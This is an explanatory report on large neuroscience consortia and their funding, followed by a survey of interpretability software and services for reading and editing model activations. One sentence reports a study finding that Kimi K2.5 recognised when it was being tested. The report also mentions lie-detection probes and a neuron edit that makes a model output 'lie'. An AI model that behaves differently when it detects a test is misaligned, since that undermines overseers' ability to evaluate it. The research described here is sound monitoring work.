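*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in September 2025, presents the main result. It describes 699 probe insertions in 139 mice from 12 laboratories, covering 279 brain regions. Of the 621,733 neurons usually cited in news reports, 75,708, or about 12 per cent, met strict criteria for being well isolated. Many of the others are signals that the software could not separate into individual cells. The main analyses cover the 201 regions with enough well-isolated neurons.

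When the pattern appeared, activity related to it occurred briefly in the visual areas. It then spread to regions in the midbrain and hindbrain, where activity built up gradually and also reflected the mouse's choice. Activity related to the coming movement and responses to the reward were almost everywhere. A laboratory that recorded from only one of these regions could easily have concluded that it had found where the mouse decides.

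The map shows which neurons are active during an event, but not which of them the mouse needs. Meshulam and colleagues note that in earlier studies, silencing a region that seemed to be involved in decisions sometimes had little effect on behaviour. To find out what each region contributes, researchers will have to silence it during this task.

The mice used the odds, but not very well. On trials with no visible pattern they were right 59 per cent of the time, but they would have been right nearly 80 per cent of the time if they had always chosen the favoured side.

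### Decisions by consent

In 2026 Hannah Bayer, the IBL's former executive director, and her colleagues published *20 lessons in team science* in the journal *Neuron*. The Simons Foundation's *The Science of Team Science* explains several of the lessons through interviews with members.

The IBL borrowed its approach from ATLAS, an experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN with thousands of contributors. Nobody in the IBL has the authority that a professor has in an ordinary laboratory. Anyone can make a proposal, and it passes if no one objects. Members can object only if they think a proposal could harm the collaboration, not just because they dislike it. Zachary Mainen, a founder of the IBL, says this process makes sure everyone has understood a proposal and gives them a chance to fix its problems.

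Groups for particular subjects, such as behaviour or publications, do most of the detailed work. At first, the professors made too many decisions without consulting others. Olivier Winter, a programmer who came from the oil industry, took no part in leadership discussions about software. When the cameras were not properly synchronised with the rest of the equipment, the professors did not treat it as urgent, and Winter had to point out that it was corrupting the data. The IBL later gave staff and junior researchers their own voting representatives, and also runs anonymous surveys.

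These measures helped, but Churchland says that the IBL still has to prevent "a few loud, strongly opinionated voices" from drowning out the others. A rule that lets anyone object is most useful to people who are comfortable objecting, and a doctoral student may not want to hold up a famous professor's plan.

Running a consortium also takes a good deal of administration. The International Brain Laboratory's *Policies* page lists a charter and 13 policies, on subjects from conflict resolution to mentorship. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative’s impacts in systems and computational neuroscience* praises the IBL for its careful policies and says programme managers are important for coordination. A group of three or four could manage with much less administration.

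### First authors and everyone else

The IBL lists itself as the first author of its big joint papers, so those papers do little to help a postdoctoral researcher find a job. The founders expected this problem and planned for each postdoc to lead a separate project on a question of their own choice. Postdocs had to divide their time between the joint work and their own projects, but they could use the collaboration's data and tools for their own papers.

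For joint papers, members drew up a table showing what each author did. It covers work such as designing the study, writing software and running experiments, and records whether each person led the work, shared it equally or helped. After some pressure from the IBL, the journal *eLife* changed its policy to publish the table. Dan Birman, a former IBL postdoc who now works as a software engineer at the Allen Institute, thinks people hiring scientists should look at the table before the order of the names.

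Probably few of them do. Bayer says first-author papers are still essential for many people looking for jobs, and she regrets that the team's work did not get more recognition. By 2021 the first few postdocs to leave the IBL had taken faculty positions, which is encouraging, but there were too few of them to show whether joining helped their careers.

Carandini points out that a postdoc who does something important for a joint paper becomes known to 21 laboratories "as someone who gets stuff done," a benefit that doesn't appear on a CV. This reputation helps most, though, when one of those laboratories is hiring.

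### What the engineers did

The IBL started with three research software engineers and now has about three times as many. The engineers built and maintain the common database and the programs that process every recording. Bayer explains that a neuroscientist can usually get by with scripts only they understand, but this stops working when 10 or 11 laboratories are collecting data.

The engineers set up dozens of automatic checks, but these missed a serious fault. A few milliseconds of data disappeared every second, which is long enough to miss whole spikes. Somebody noticed the fault while looking at the data. Birman advises showing raw data to the person doing the experiment as early as possible, ideally during the recording.

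Standard tools also failed more often than expected. When members ran widely used programs on all of the IBL's data, the programs failed on some recordings. A laboratory with 20 recordings might never see such a failure, or might dismiss it as a one-off. The engineers therefore built test sets that covered the full variety of the data and split programs into parts that they could check separately. For the map, they used their own modified version of a popular spike-sorting program. Lin similarly found errors in interpretability tools by running them on many models.

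Gaëlle Chapuis and Winter, who lead the IBL's engineers, say in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience needs a career path for software engineers* that the map would have been impossible without engineers, and that the same tools and data sped up more than 30 smaller projects. They are arguing for their own profession, but the number of projects is a good sign that the work had value beyond the map.

They also explain why universities find it hard to keep such engineers. Personnel departments have no suitable category for them, so an engineer with many years of experience may have the title and pay of a postdoc. The engineer usually works for one professor and depends on that professor's grants. When the grant ends, the engineer may leave, leaving nobody who knows how the software works. In a consortium, the engineer may also get conflicting instructions from the local professor and the lead engineer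 at another university.

Chapuis and Winter would prefer universities to employ engineers in a permanent central team. Princeton's department pays the salaries or splits them with the laboratories that need the work, and the team at Janelia bills laboratories by the hour. ETAPS, a European organisation for software research, describes a university team that recovers about 90 per cent of its cost from the projects it works on. ETAPS considers this share too high, because engineers also need time for training that no project will pay for. They probably also need time for maintenance that no project will pay for.

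Research well beyond neuroscience needs software engineers. SocRSE's *Why research needs RSEs* cites an estimate that at least 69 per cent of British research in 2015–16, worth about £4 billion, relied on software. Interpretability groups at universities probably have even more trouble keeping engineers, because AI companies want to hire the same people.

### From one project to many

The IBL is becoming a central engineering team that works for other people's projects. According to IBL Core's *History*, the engineers first supported the brain-wide map. They then helped members with a larger number of smaller studies and learned to adapt their tools to different experiments. As those studies finish, the team is taking on outside partners.

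Keeping the engineering team together after the original project makes sense. Outsiders were already asking for the tools by 2021, and the engineers know things about the data and software that they have never written down. If the team broke up, most of that knowledge would be lost, and the next laboratory to attempt a large study would have to hire new engineers and repeat many of the same mistakes.

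Partners don't have to adopt the mouse task or the IBL's equipment. They bring their own data or use the IBL's existing data, and the engineers help with storage, spike sorting, video analysis and quality control. One new project records from several brain regions at once while mice learn a task with their whiskers, and IBL Core is helping to analyse the recordings and check their quality. A Simons Foundation grant makes the service free, though partners pay to collect their own data, as the International Brain Laboratory's *We're seeking new project partners* explains. In return for the help, partners have to release the data publicly.

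The first applicants to IBL Core sent in two-page proposals by November 2025, and successful applicants could expect to start work in summer 2026. The IBL Core team and the applicants it accepts agree beforehand on who will do what, and the team reviews its resources every quarter. It can support only a limited number of projects and cannot yet take data covered by American or European privacy rules, which probably excludes most recordings from patients.

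As a result, the IBL now looks more like a small dedicated institute that serves outsiders than like a consortium. It resembles OpenScope, except that the partners run their own experiments. The arrangement depends heavily on one foundation, and the team is already looking for partners to join it in applying for other grants.

### Eight years on one task

The IBL launched in 2017 and published its study of behaviour in 2021. The study of recordings followed in May 2025 and the map four months later, so the main result took eight years. Members could use the data well before then, but a funder who wanted early results would have seen few in the first few years. Some of the delay came from working out how to make different laboratories comparable, and a second consortium could reuse much of that work.

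All of the mice did the same task, which let the IBL combine their recordings. But this also limits the map to one kind of decision, based on vision and recent experience, in mice that had already learned the task. Of the 206 mice in the behaviour study, only 98 mastered the full version of the task. The IBL's methods are also less suited to studying learning, because mice still learned at different speeds in different laboratories. The founders had planned to use three recording methods, but the map uses only Neuropixels.

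An essay in The Transmitter argues that large projects can stifle young scientists' independence and that early-career researchers should be supported instead. The IBL's postdocs did get their own projects, which answers part of this criticism. But the money and time spent on one task couldn't be spent on others, and nobody can know what 12 laboratories would have found if each had followed its own ideas. Carandini describes the IBL as a middle way between central direction and separate laboratories. He calls separate laboratories creative but disorganised and prone to duplicating work.

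An interpretability consortium could skip the most laborious part of what the IBL did, because it would have no animals to feed and care for. Members would still need to agree on prompts, tests and analysis, and they could not take eight years to do so because models change so quickly.

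## Did the large neuroscience programmes repay their cost?

The International Brain Laboratory had support from its two founding charities and from the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, which began in 2014. Europe launched its Human Brain Project at about the same time. The BRAIN Initiative divided its money among many laboratories and was probably good value, though the evidence is weaker than it first looks. The Human Brain Project spent €607 million but never came close to the goal it was funded to achieve.

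### Papers and citations per dollar

Discoveries are very hard to price, so evaluators usually count papers and citations. In *The NIH BRAIN Initiative’s impacts in systems and computational neuroscience*, Farah Bader and colleagues count both for about $1 billion of BRAIN grants for research on brain circuits. They compare these grants with 127 of the NIH's ordinary project grants in the same broad field. A full team grant supports several laboratories for five years and typically costs $2.9 million a year. The table shows medians.

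| Type of grant | Papers | Citations | Relative Citation Ratio | Papers per $1 million | Citations per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAIN, full team | 25 | 669 | 2.6 | 2 | 195 |
| BRAIN, single project | 4 | 48 | 1.7 | 2 | 14 |
| BRAIN, computational tools | 9 | 79 | 1.2 | 7 | 23 |
| Ordinary NIH project | 9 | 191 | 1.1 | 5 | 117 |

The Relative Citation Ratio (RCR) corrects for the fact that old papers and papers in busy fields collect more citations. In simplified form,

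RCR = citations to the paper ÷ typical citations to papers on the same topic from the same year

A paper's topic is the set of papers that other scientists cite alongside it. If similar papers from the same year typically have 10 citations, a paper with 26 scores 2.6.

According to the table, team grants produced fewer papers per dollar than ordinary grants but two-thirds more citations. But the figure of 195 citations per $1 million for team grants is hard to reconcile with the others. The typical team grant had about 27 citations per paper (669 ÷ 25), so two papers per $1 million should bring about 54 citations. The same calculation for ordinary grants gives 106, which is close to the published 117. Calculations from medians don't have to match exactly, but such a large gap suggests a mistake or an unusual way of counting. If 54 is closer to the correct figure, team grants earned about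 half as many citations per dollar as ordinary ones.

A comparison with BRAIN's own single-project grants is probably fairer, because both kinds of grant went to people who had applied to the same programme. By 2023 the NIH had spent $280.7 million on 22 full team grants, which produced 618 papers, and $312.2 million on 137 single-project grants, which produced 624. The cost per paper was about the same, but the typical team paper had an RCR of 2.6, compared with 1.7 for the typical single-project paper. This is decent evidence that the teams' papers were more influential.

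This doesn't show that working in a team made the papers well cited. Reviewers chose the groups they thought strongest, and those groups might have written well-cited papers anyway. Large teams also have more members to cite the team's work. Bader and colleagues work for the NIH and helped design some of the grants they evaluate.

Citations are a particularly poor measure of tools. BRAIN spent $65 million on grants for computational tools. Papers from those grants had an RCR barely higher than papers from ordinary grants, but many people use a program without citing it, as happened with Janelia's calcium dataset. Bader and colleagues therefore also looked at stars on GitHub, which programmers use to share code and mark projects they like. Software for calcium imaging was among the most popular. Stars are only a rough guide, since giving one takes a single click. Still, a funder who judged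 shared software by citations alone would probably fund too little of it.

### Three years before five

Teams could apply for a three-year exploratory grant, typically about $1 million a year, before competing for a full one. Of the 17 exploratory team grants from 2014 and 2015, 59 per cent led to a full team grant and 76 per cent led to a later NIH grant of any kind. Only 13 per cent of BRAIN's exploratory single-project grants led to a full single-project grant.

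Bader and colleagues call the staged design highly successful. That 59 per cent of the teams advanced mostly shows that later reviewers liked them too, so it is weak evidence about the science. The savings are clearer. The seven of 17 teams that did not advance cost the NIH about $3 million each, or $21 million in total, while full grants for all seven would have cost about $100 million. Some of those teams might have done good work with the money.

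The exploratory stage was also optional, which kept the programme open to groups that already had good preliminary results. Eleven of the 20 full teams had not gone through it, including three that had relied on funders outside the NIH.

After a team won a full grant, an outside board visited it every year. The board included an official from the NIH or the National Science Foundation, a scientist from another BRAIN team and an invited scientist. Bader and colleagues consider the visits one of the most valuable parts of the programme. Each team also had to have its own staff to manage and share data, so that the researchers didn't have to do it all themselves.

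### A brain in ten years

Henry Markram, already a respected experimenter, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. His team set out to simulate a small column of a rat's cortex on an IBM supercomputer. In a 2009 TED talk, he proposed simulating a whole human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. "We can do it within 10 years," he said. He suggested that the simulation would help scientists discover drugs, replace some animal experiments and design faster computers.

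The European Commission was then planning a competition for ten-year "flagship" projects of about €1 billion each, partly to help European industry catch up in digital technology. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* describes how 25 experts, whose names the Commission kept secret, chose two winners from six finalists in January 2013. They picked Markram's Human Brain Project and a project on graphene. The panel included at least one neuroscientist, along with experts from other fields.

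The competition encouraged exaggeration. Christoph Ebell, who later became the Human Brain Project's executive director, recalled that people would ask for a more exciting proposal, and that soon even the scientists were repeating the promises. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved, doubts that the project would have been funded without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, the project needed the promise that later did most to damage its reputation.

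Many neuroscientists thought at the time that the goal made little sense. Frégnac and Laurent (2014) pointed out in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* that nobody had a detailed wiring map of the human brain to base the simulation on, or a common format for the data that would go into it. Above all, the project had no biological hypotheses for the simulation to test. Without them, it is hard to say whether a simulation of any size has succeeded.

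Supporters replied that biologists had also criticised the Human Genome Project, which read out all of human DNA, and that the project had proved them wrong. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mostly technical obstacles. They also rejected a comparison with CERN, where physicists share large instruments to test carefully constructed hypotheses. Both had joined the Human Brain Project despite their doubts, hoping the scientists would work out the details together.

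### The revolt of 2014

Three people, including Markram, ran the project's executive committee. In 2014 they decided to cut most of its research on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces things like memory and attention. Eighteen laboratories left as a result.

Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) reports that 154 European neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter on 7 July. More than 800 eventually signed it. *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) criticises the project's narrow approach and its management, and asks for a transparent review. If the Commission could not provide one, the signatories wanted it to give the money to individual scientists through ordinary grants.

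They also promised not to apply for the "partnering projects". The threat was serious because the Commission planned to pay only about half of the €1 billion. Scientists in these projects were to raise the rest from other funders, mainly national ones, and then ask the project's managers to accept their work. Frégnac and Laurent asked why anyone would want to join on those terms.

According to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, the project's leaders said they were "saddened" by the letter and invited the signatories to talk. A mediation committee of 27 scientists then examined both sides' arguments, and in March 2015 all but two members agreed with the critics on almost every point. They found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed the money, and that board members' own projects had benefited from its decisions. Markram also sat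 on all the advisory boards while reporting to them. The committee advised the project to divide the simulation into smaller, better-defined goals, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015).

One committee member, Peter Dayan, had signed the open letter, so the committee was not entirely neutral. But the conflicts of interest were documented, and the project accepted the criticism. *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project*, in Physics Today, reports that the project's board had already voted on 26 February to disband the three-person executive committee. A larger board took over, cognitive neuroscience returned to the main programme, and every group had to reapply for funding every two years.

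Scientific American blames the Commission more than Markram. Frégnac and Laurent similarly note that even grants of a few tens of thousands of euros usually come with strict oversight, yet the Commission gave one university and three scientists nearly all the power over a huge public project. The graphene project, by contrast, put the leaders of all its parts on its executive board. It also had an easier task, since its members only had to find uses for a material that already existed.

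Zachary Mainen, who helped organise the letter, later co-founded the International Brain Laboratory. This history makes the laboratory's practice of deciding by consent easier to understand. Mainen and other critics had few objections to collaboration itself, and they supported the Human Brain Project's plans to build computational tools.

### What €607 million bought

National funders remained reluctant to contribute to the Human Brain Project. It received €607 million in total, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. About 500 scientists worked on it until it ended in September 2023, but they did not simulate a human brain.

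The programmes produced a good deal of useful work. The Human Brain Project's best-known result is an atlas with three-dimensional maps of about 200 brain regions, based on post-mortem tissue. While making it, researchers found six previously unknown regions in the front of the brain. Another group built a detailed model of part of the hippocampus, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. In a French clinical trial with 356 patients, doctors tested whether personal brain models can help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start. Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific director from 2016, also points to 160 free digital tools in an interview in Helmholtz's *Human Brain Project*.

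The project's closing report, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, counts 3,137 publications, including 2,252 journal articles. This is about 3.7 journal articles per €1 million, or 3.4 per $1 million at the exchange rate of the time. BRAIN's full team grants produced 2.2 papers per $1 million. The project that many neuroscientists regard as a failure therefore produced more papers per dollar than one they generally regard as a success, which is a good reason not to judge either by its number of papers.

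Critics mostly complained that the results didn't fit together. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," said Frégnac. In 2016 the project launched six platforms, for subjects such as simulation and robotics, that were at first largely unconnected. Staff only seriously tried to connect them in the project's last three years. David Hansel, an outside neuroscientist, thought the project had never had a list of sensible questions to answer.

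The platforms became EBRAINS, a public service that offers brain maps, data, simulation software and access to computers. John Ngai, the head of the BRAIN Initiative, called it a valuable tool with more services than similar platforms elsewhere. EBRAINS almost lost its main source of money in March 2023, six months before the Human Brain Project ended, when the Commission turned down its application for €38 million. After negotiations, the Commission reopened the competition and later approved a grant.

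According to EBRAINS, that grant of €37,995,292 runs from January 2024 to December 2026. It comes to less than €13 million a year, roughly a fifth of the original project's annual spending. The Commission invited applications for another €32 million by June 2026. reflecta's *Implementing digital services to empower neuroscience research* lists the operation of existing services among the costs the new money would cover. Money for upkeep is unusual and welcome, but users can't count on much beyond the current grant if a platform has to win a new competition every three years.

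The Human Brain Project was poor value as a way to simulate the brain, but its atlases, software and medical studies may have been reasonable value. The European Commission could have funded those directly and more cheaply if it had not needed such an ambitious goal.

### Should anyone make very large bets?

The physicist Alvin Weinberg worried in 1961 that large projects led scientists to spend "money instead of thought". The Transmitter's *Neuroscience needs to empower early-career researchers, not fund moon shots* suggests that if you ask 100 neuroscientists what a huge project should do, you might get 50 answers. Any single choice is then probably wrong, and the money would do more good spread over several smaller attempts.

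The essay also predicts that an established scientist would lead any very large project. The plan would probably be a bigger version of an idea already funded for decades, and young researchers would join because the funding was there. In the United States, the average age of scientists winning their first major NIH grant rose from about 35 in 1980 to 44 in 2020. Young scientists do wait a long time for independence, but large projects can't be the main cause, since most of the rise probably came before neuroscience had many of them.

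Defenders of large projects reply that some data will be necessary whichever theory turns out to be right. Their best example is the Human Genome Project. Many biologists opposed it, but they expected someone to sequence the whole genome eventually, and doing so quickly and systematically was better than doing it in pieces over several decades. The essay accepts this argument for the genome but doubts that neuroscientists agree on anything comparable.

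Neuroscientists may agree on more than the essay suggests. People with quite different theories look up neurons in the fly's wiring map and use Neuropixels, which the essay itself praises as a "medium bet". The Human Brain Project's atlas is useful in the same way. But its simulation of the whole brain was worth building only if Markram was right that enough detail would lead to understanding. A funder can therefore ask whether scientists who disagree with a project's leaders would still want what the project makes.

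In interpretability, software that reads activations passes this test easily. A very large dictionary of features is riskier to fund, because some researchers doubt that features are the right units to look for.

Most neuroscientists seem to want some large projects but not too many. Michael Stryker, who has been closely involved with the Allen Institute almost since it began, told The Transmitter that large-scale science should take no more than 10 per cent of the overall effort. Most of the other scientists in the article also saw a place for big teams but thought individuals and small groups have the best ideas. Stryker's 10 per cent is only a rule of thumb. Team grants made up 19 per cent of BRAIN's budget in 2023, but BRAIN is one of several sources of US neuroscience funding.

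The BRAIN Initiative also met considerable scepticism when President Obama announced it in 2013. In response, American officials put it on hold and asked 15 neuroscientists to define it through a year of discussions and public workshops. The panel chose to develop tools for measuring and influencing brain activity, and many teams then competed for grants, so the programme did not depend on one person's theory being right. The year's delay and the less exciting slogan were minor drawbacks compared with what happened in Europe.

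### How BRAIN lost half its budget

Miller, Chen and colleagues report in *The BRAIN Initiative* (2024) that by 2024 BRAIN had supported 1,705 lead scientists at 265 institutions. Its results included the first complete atlas of cell types in a mammal's brain, that of a mouse. The programme's budget then fell by more than half in two years, for reasons that had little to do with its results.

Congress funds BRAIN through the NIH's regular budget and the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set the amount it would provide each year up to 2026. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* and, for 2026, from SfN's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

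| Fiscal year | Regular budget | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

BRAIN's funding problems began in 2023, which looked like its best year. Its Cures Act money rose by $298 million, and Congress used the increase to cut its regular budget by $238 million. When the Cures Act money fell again, as scheduled in the law, Congress did not restore the regular budget. Nearly all of the recovery in 2026 also came from the Cures Act, which provides nothing after that year.

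The cut affected small laboratories too. The NIH stopped accepting new applications for BRAIN's single-project circuit grants, according to Miller and colleagues. Meanwhile, its priorities for the coming years included several large programmes, such as the mouse-mapping effort BRAIN CONNECTS. Large projects are hard to stop halfway, so it is easier to save money by not funding new small ones. This partly supports critics' fear that large projects crowd out small ones, at least when budgets shrink.

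In spring 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress to give the BRAIN Initiative $468 million for 2027, as The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports. That is twice its current regular budget of $234 million. If Congress keeps the regular budget at that level, BRAIN will have about a third of what it had in 2023. Congress had still not decided by early December, and the temporary measure funding the government was due to expire on 11 December.

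Uncertainty also makes research harder to plan. On 31 August 2026 the NIH announced a new BRAIN grant of about $1 million a year for teams of three to six lead scientists, roughly a third of what a full team grant used to pay. Applicants had 38 days to find partners and write a proposal. *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (The Transmitter, 2026) quotes a former recipient who called a month "crazy".

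BRAIN's supporters knew for ten years that the Cures Act funding would end, but they could not protect the programme because both of its funding sources depended on Congress. Several funders would have helped only if some had kept paying when others stopped. The maintainers of interpretability tools could face the same problem if one large temporary grant leads their regular donors to think their support is no longer needed.

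## How do researchers look inside a model today, and which models can they reach?

Interpretability has no programme on the scale of the BRAIN Initiative. Most of its shared tools are free software libraries, and anyone with a small open-weight model and a suitable GPU can start recording activations within minutes. Very large models need much more engineering, and outsiders generally can't access the internals of closed ones.

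Researchers use three libraries for much of their everyday interpretability work. TransformerLens, which dates from 2022, gives them named hook points and stores the activations that pass through them. NNsight lets researchers insert their own code almost anywhere in a model, and nnterp builds on NNsight by giving matching parts of different models the same names.

### Three neurons, step by step

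The experiment that turned "truth" into "lie" illustrates what such a library does. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, and each of the model's 32 layers adds its results to those numbers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then 14,336 neurons process each token separately. Together the neurons add

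*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + … + *h*₁₄₃₃₆*w*₁₄₃₃₆

to the residual stream, where *hᵢ* is the activation of neuron *i* and *wᵢ* is a fixed list of 4,096 weights. A neuron with a high activation therefore pushes the total strongly in its own direction.

To record the neurons, the researcher attaches a hook, a short piece of code that runs when the computation reaches the hook point and copies the *h*'s. To alter them, the hook overwrites some of the *h*'s before the model adds up the total. Setting neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 changes the residual stream by

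(10 − *h*₃₉₄)*w*₃₉₄ + (10 − *h*₅₄₉₀)*w*₅₄₉₀ + (10 − *h*₈₉₂₉)*w*₈₉₂₉

The 15 layers that follow work from the altered total, and by the end "lie" has a higher score than "truth".

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare two ways to write this edit. In plain PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build neural networks, it takes six lines of code. Researchers have to define a hook, attach it, run the model and then remove the hook. If they forget to remove it, their next experiment runs on an edited model. NNsight needs three lines and removes the hook automatically.

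TransformerLens makes it convenient to look at many places in a model at once. In an example from its migration guide, one command runs GPT-2 on "The quick brown fox" and returns the model's predictions and a store of activations. The researcher can then look up any hook point by name, such as "blocks.0.hook_in", the input to the first layer.

### Why new models break old code

TransformerLens originally got its common names by rewriting every supported model to fit a single design. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026), the library's main maintainer, calls adding new models the biggest pain point of the older versions, because each new architecture took a lot of work and any difference from the model developer's own version could introduce errors. Requests for missing models kept piling up.

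NNsight avoids the rewriting by running the developer's own version of the model, usually from Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open weights. This keeps the model's behaviour exact, but the names of its parts still differ from one model to another. The layers are under "transformer.h" in GPT-2 and under "model.layers" in Llama, so code written for one fails on the other. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) presents a small software library that translates the names. A researcher can write "layers_output[5]" to reach the same place in more than 50 model variants, including GPT-2, Llama and Gemma.

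A wrong name at least produces an error message. Dumas also describes a worse case, in which an update to Hugging Face's Transformers library changed how Llama and Qwen layers return their activations. Before the update, the layers returned a group of items with the activations first, so researchers' code took the first item. Afterwards the layers returned the activations directly, and the same code could select only the first text in a batch, so many experiments continued with the wrong data.

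When nnterp loads a model, it checks that the activations have the right shape, that each token's attention weights add up to 1, that an edit changes the output, and that skipping a layer works correctly. These checks caught the problem on the day of the update. Dumas calls them sanity checks because they could still miss subtler mistakes.

TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, also stopped rewriting models. It keeps the Hugging Face version and connects it to the common names through a separate adapter for each architecture. The library now supports 48 architectures, compared with about two dozen model families when version 2.0 was released.

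Version 3.0 also stopped adjusting the weights on loading by default. Older versions did this to make the activations easier to analyse, and users can still ask for it. Two researchers can therefore get different values from the same hook point in the same model. Neuroscientists had a similar problem with column names in Neurodata Without Borders.

Some new models also contain parts that older ones lack. According to vLLM, a project that makes software for serving models, each layer of Thinking Machines' Inkling contains four short convolutions, small filters that mix a token with its close neighbours. One of them acts on the output of attention, so a hook point called "attention output" could mean the numbers before or after the filter, and somebody has to choose and tell the users. Such choices come up often. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) lists two new architectures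 added on one day in August 2026, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Tencent, with explanations of a new kind of attention and a modified residual stream.

AI may soon do most of the routine work. Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to draft adapters, and Lin used AI to help build interp-engine, directing and checking its work. Writing adapters suits AI agents because a program can compare the adapted model's predictions with the original's. But this comparison can miss a misplaced hook, since reading the wrong activation doesn't change the model's predictions. Comparing activations across several tools, as Lin did, is a better way to catch that mistake.

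### Getting activations out of a fast server

Companies that serve models to customers rarely use Hugging Face's library, because it is slow. They use inference servers such as vLLM and SGLang, which are fast partly because they discard activations as soon as the next step has used them. Storing activations takes a lot of space. Goodfire's recording of one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking took up about 11 kilobytes per token, more than 2,000 times as much as the text, which takes about 4 bytes per token.

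Inference servers make it hard to attach a hook, too. They split each layer of a large model across several GPUs, so each GPU may hold only part of an activation. They also often record a sequence of GPU instructions in advance and replay it, so a researcher's code can't run between the instructions.

Goodfire's engineers avoided these problems by simplifying the task. They recorded the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their partial results, so they didn't have to assemble the pieces themselves. They also had the model read existing text instead of writing new text. A model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one, and the prerecorded instructions mainly help with writing, so the engineers could do without them.

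The engineers still had to move the data without delaying the model. Their software first copies each activation to a spare area of GPU memory, which is very fast. A separate process then moves it to ordinary memory, and another sorts it by document and writes it to disk. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would have taken close to a week on the same machines, instead of one night. The engineers later extended the server to steer Kimi's reasoning as the model wrote it.

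Most university groups lack the resources to modify a server for one experiment, but newer tools do much of this work for them. *vLLM-Lens* describes a free add-on for vLLM, released through the British government's GitHub account. Its developers timed it on a model with 30 billion weights, recording one layer while the model answered 1,000 prompts. It was about 8 times as fast as Hugging Face's library, 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, and about 20 per cent slower than vLLM with no recording. The version of NNsight for vLLM was about 11 times slower than vLLM-Lens, but an unreleased update had already matched vLLM-Lens's speed on a single GPU.

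The add-on also works with very large models. On 16 GPUs, it took under four and a half minutes to run three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights. The developers wanted to support models this large partly because a recent study by Read and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 recognised when it was being tested. The study did not find this in smaller models, so a researcher with only small models would have missed it.

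At its release, vLLM-Lens could read and change only the residual stream. Interp-engine, which also runs on vLLM, offers all 34 of its hook points at close to normal serving speed. Lin reports that interp-engine has more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a demonstration on the same model, it finished a single generation in about a seventh of the time. The throughput gain probably matters more to a busy public site like Neuronpedia, and the faster single generation to a researcher waiting for one result.

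vLLM has since gained a built-in way to save activations. The developers of DMI, another recording tool, report that it captures about 13 times as much data per token while slowing a small model much less. Each of these tools performs best in its own developers' tests, so users would benefit from an independent comparison on the same machines.

### Sending the experiment to the model

Faster software doesn't help a researcher who has no GPUs. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the shared service that runs NNsight experiments, keeps large open-weight models loaded so that researchers can use them from a laptop. NDIF started with a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*.

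To run the three-neuron experiment on NDIF, the researcher adds "remote=True" to the code. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NNsight turns the experiment into a list of operations, such as "take the input to this part of layer 16" and "set these three values to 10". It sends the list to NDIF, which passes it to the GPUs that hold the model. If the model is split across several GPUs, each gets the whole list and applies it to its own share of the weights. The model runs with the extra operations in place, and NDIF returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

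This saves a lot of data transfer in an experiment called activation patching. A researcher might first run a model on "The capital of France is" and save one of its activations. The next prompt is "The capital of Italy is", but this time the researcher replaces the corresponding activation with the saved one. If *d* is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", the effect of the replacement is

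effect = (*d*(patched) − *d*(Italy)) / (*d*(France) − *d*(Italy))

An effect of 0 means that the replacement left the scores unchanged, and 1 means that it moved them all the way to the French answer. NDIF can run the whole calculation on the servers that host the model and return one number. Petals, an older system that pools volunteers' GPUs, has to send the activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then receive them back.

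Many people can use the same copy of a model on NDIF, because each person's edits apply only to their own request. On an ordinary supercomputer, researchers reserve machines and load the weights themselves, which takes longer for larger models. In tests on models of up to 66 billion weights, sending the experiment to NDIF was faster than this for models with 3 billion weights or more. Anthropic had earlier built an internal system called Garçon for inspecting models remotely. It let researchers run any code, which made sharing a model unsafe. Each user therefore needed a separate copy.

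NDIF is free and open for use. NDIF's *The Fabric* offers computing to researchers and teachers who work at an American institution or with someone who does. People who don't write code can run experiments in a web app called Workbench. The NNsight library is available worldwide.

The hardware is modest by AI industry standards. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four older A40s each. The eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at its usual precision, which leaves too little room for a second model of that size. NDIF marks two smaller Llama models as "hot" and lists Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 as "warm", which presumably means users have to wait for them to load. Kimi K3, at 1,560 gigabytes, would not fit on the H200 machine.

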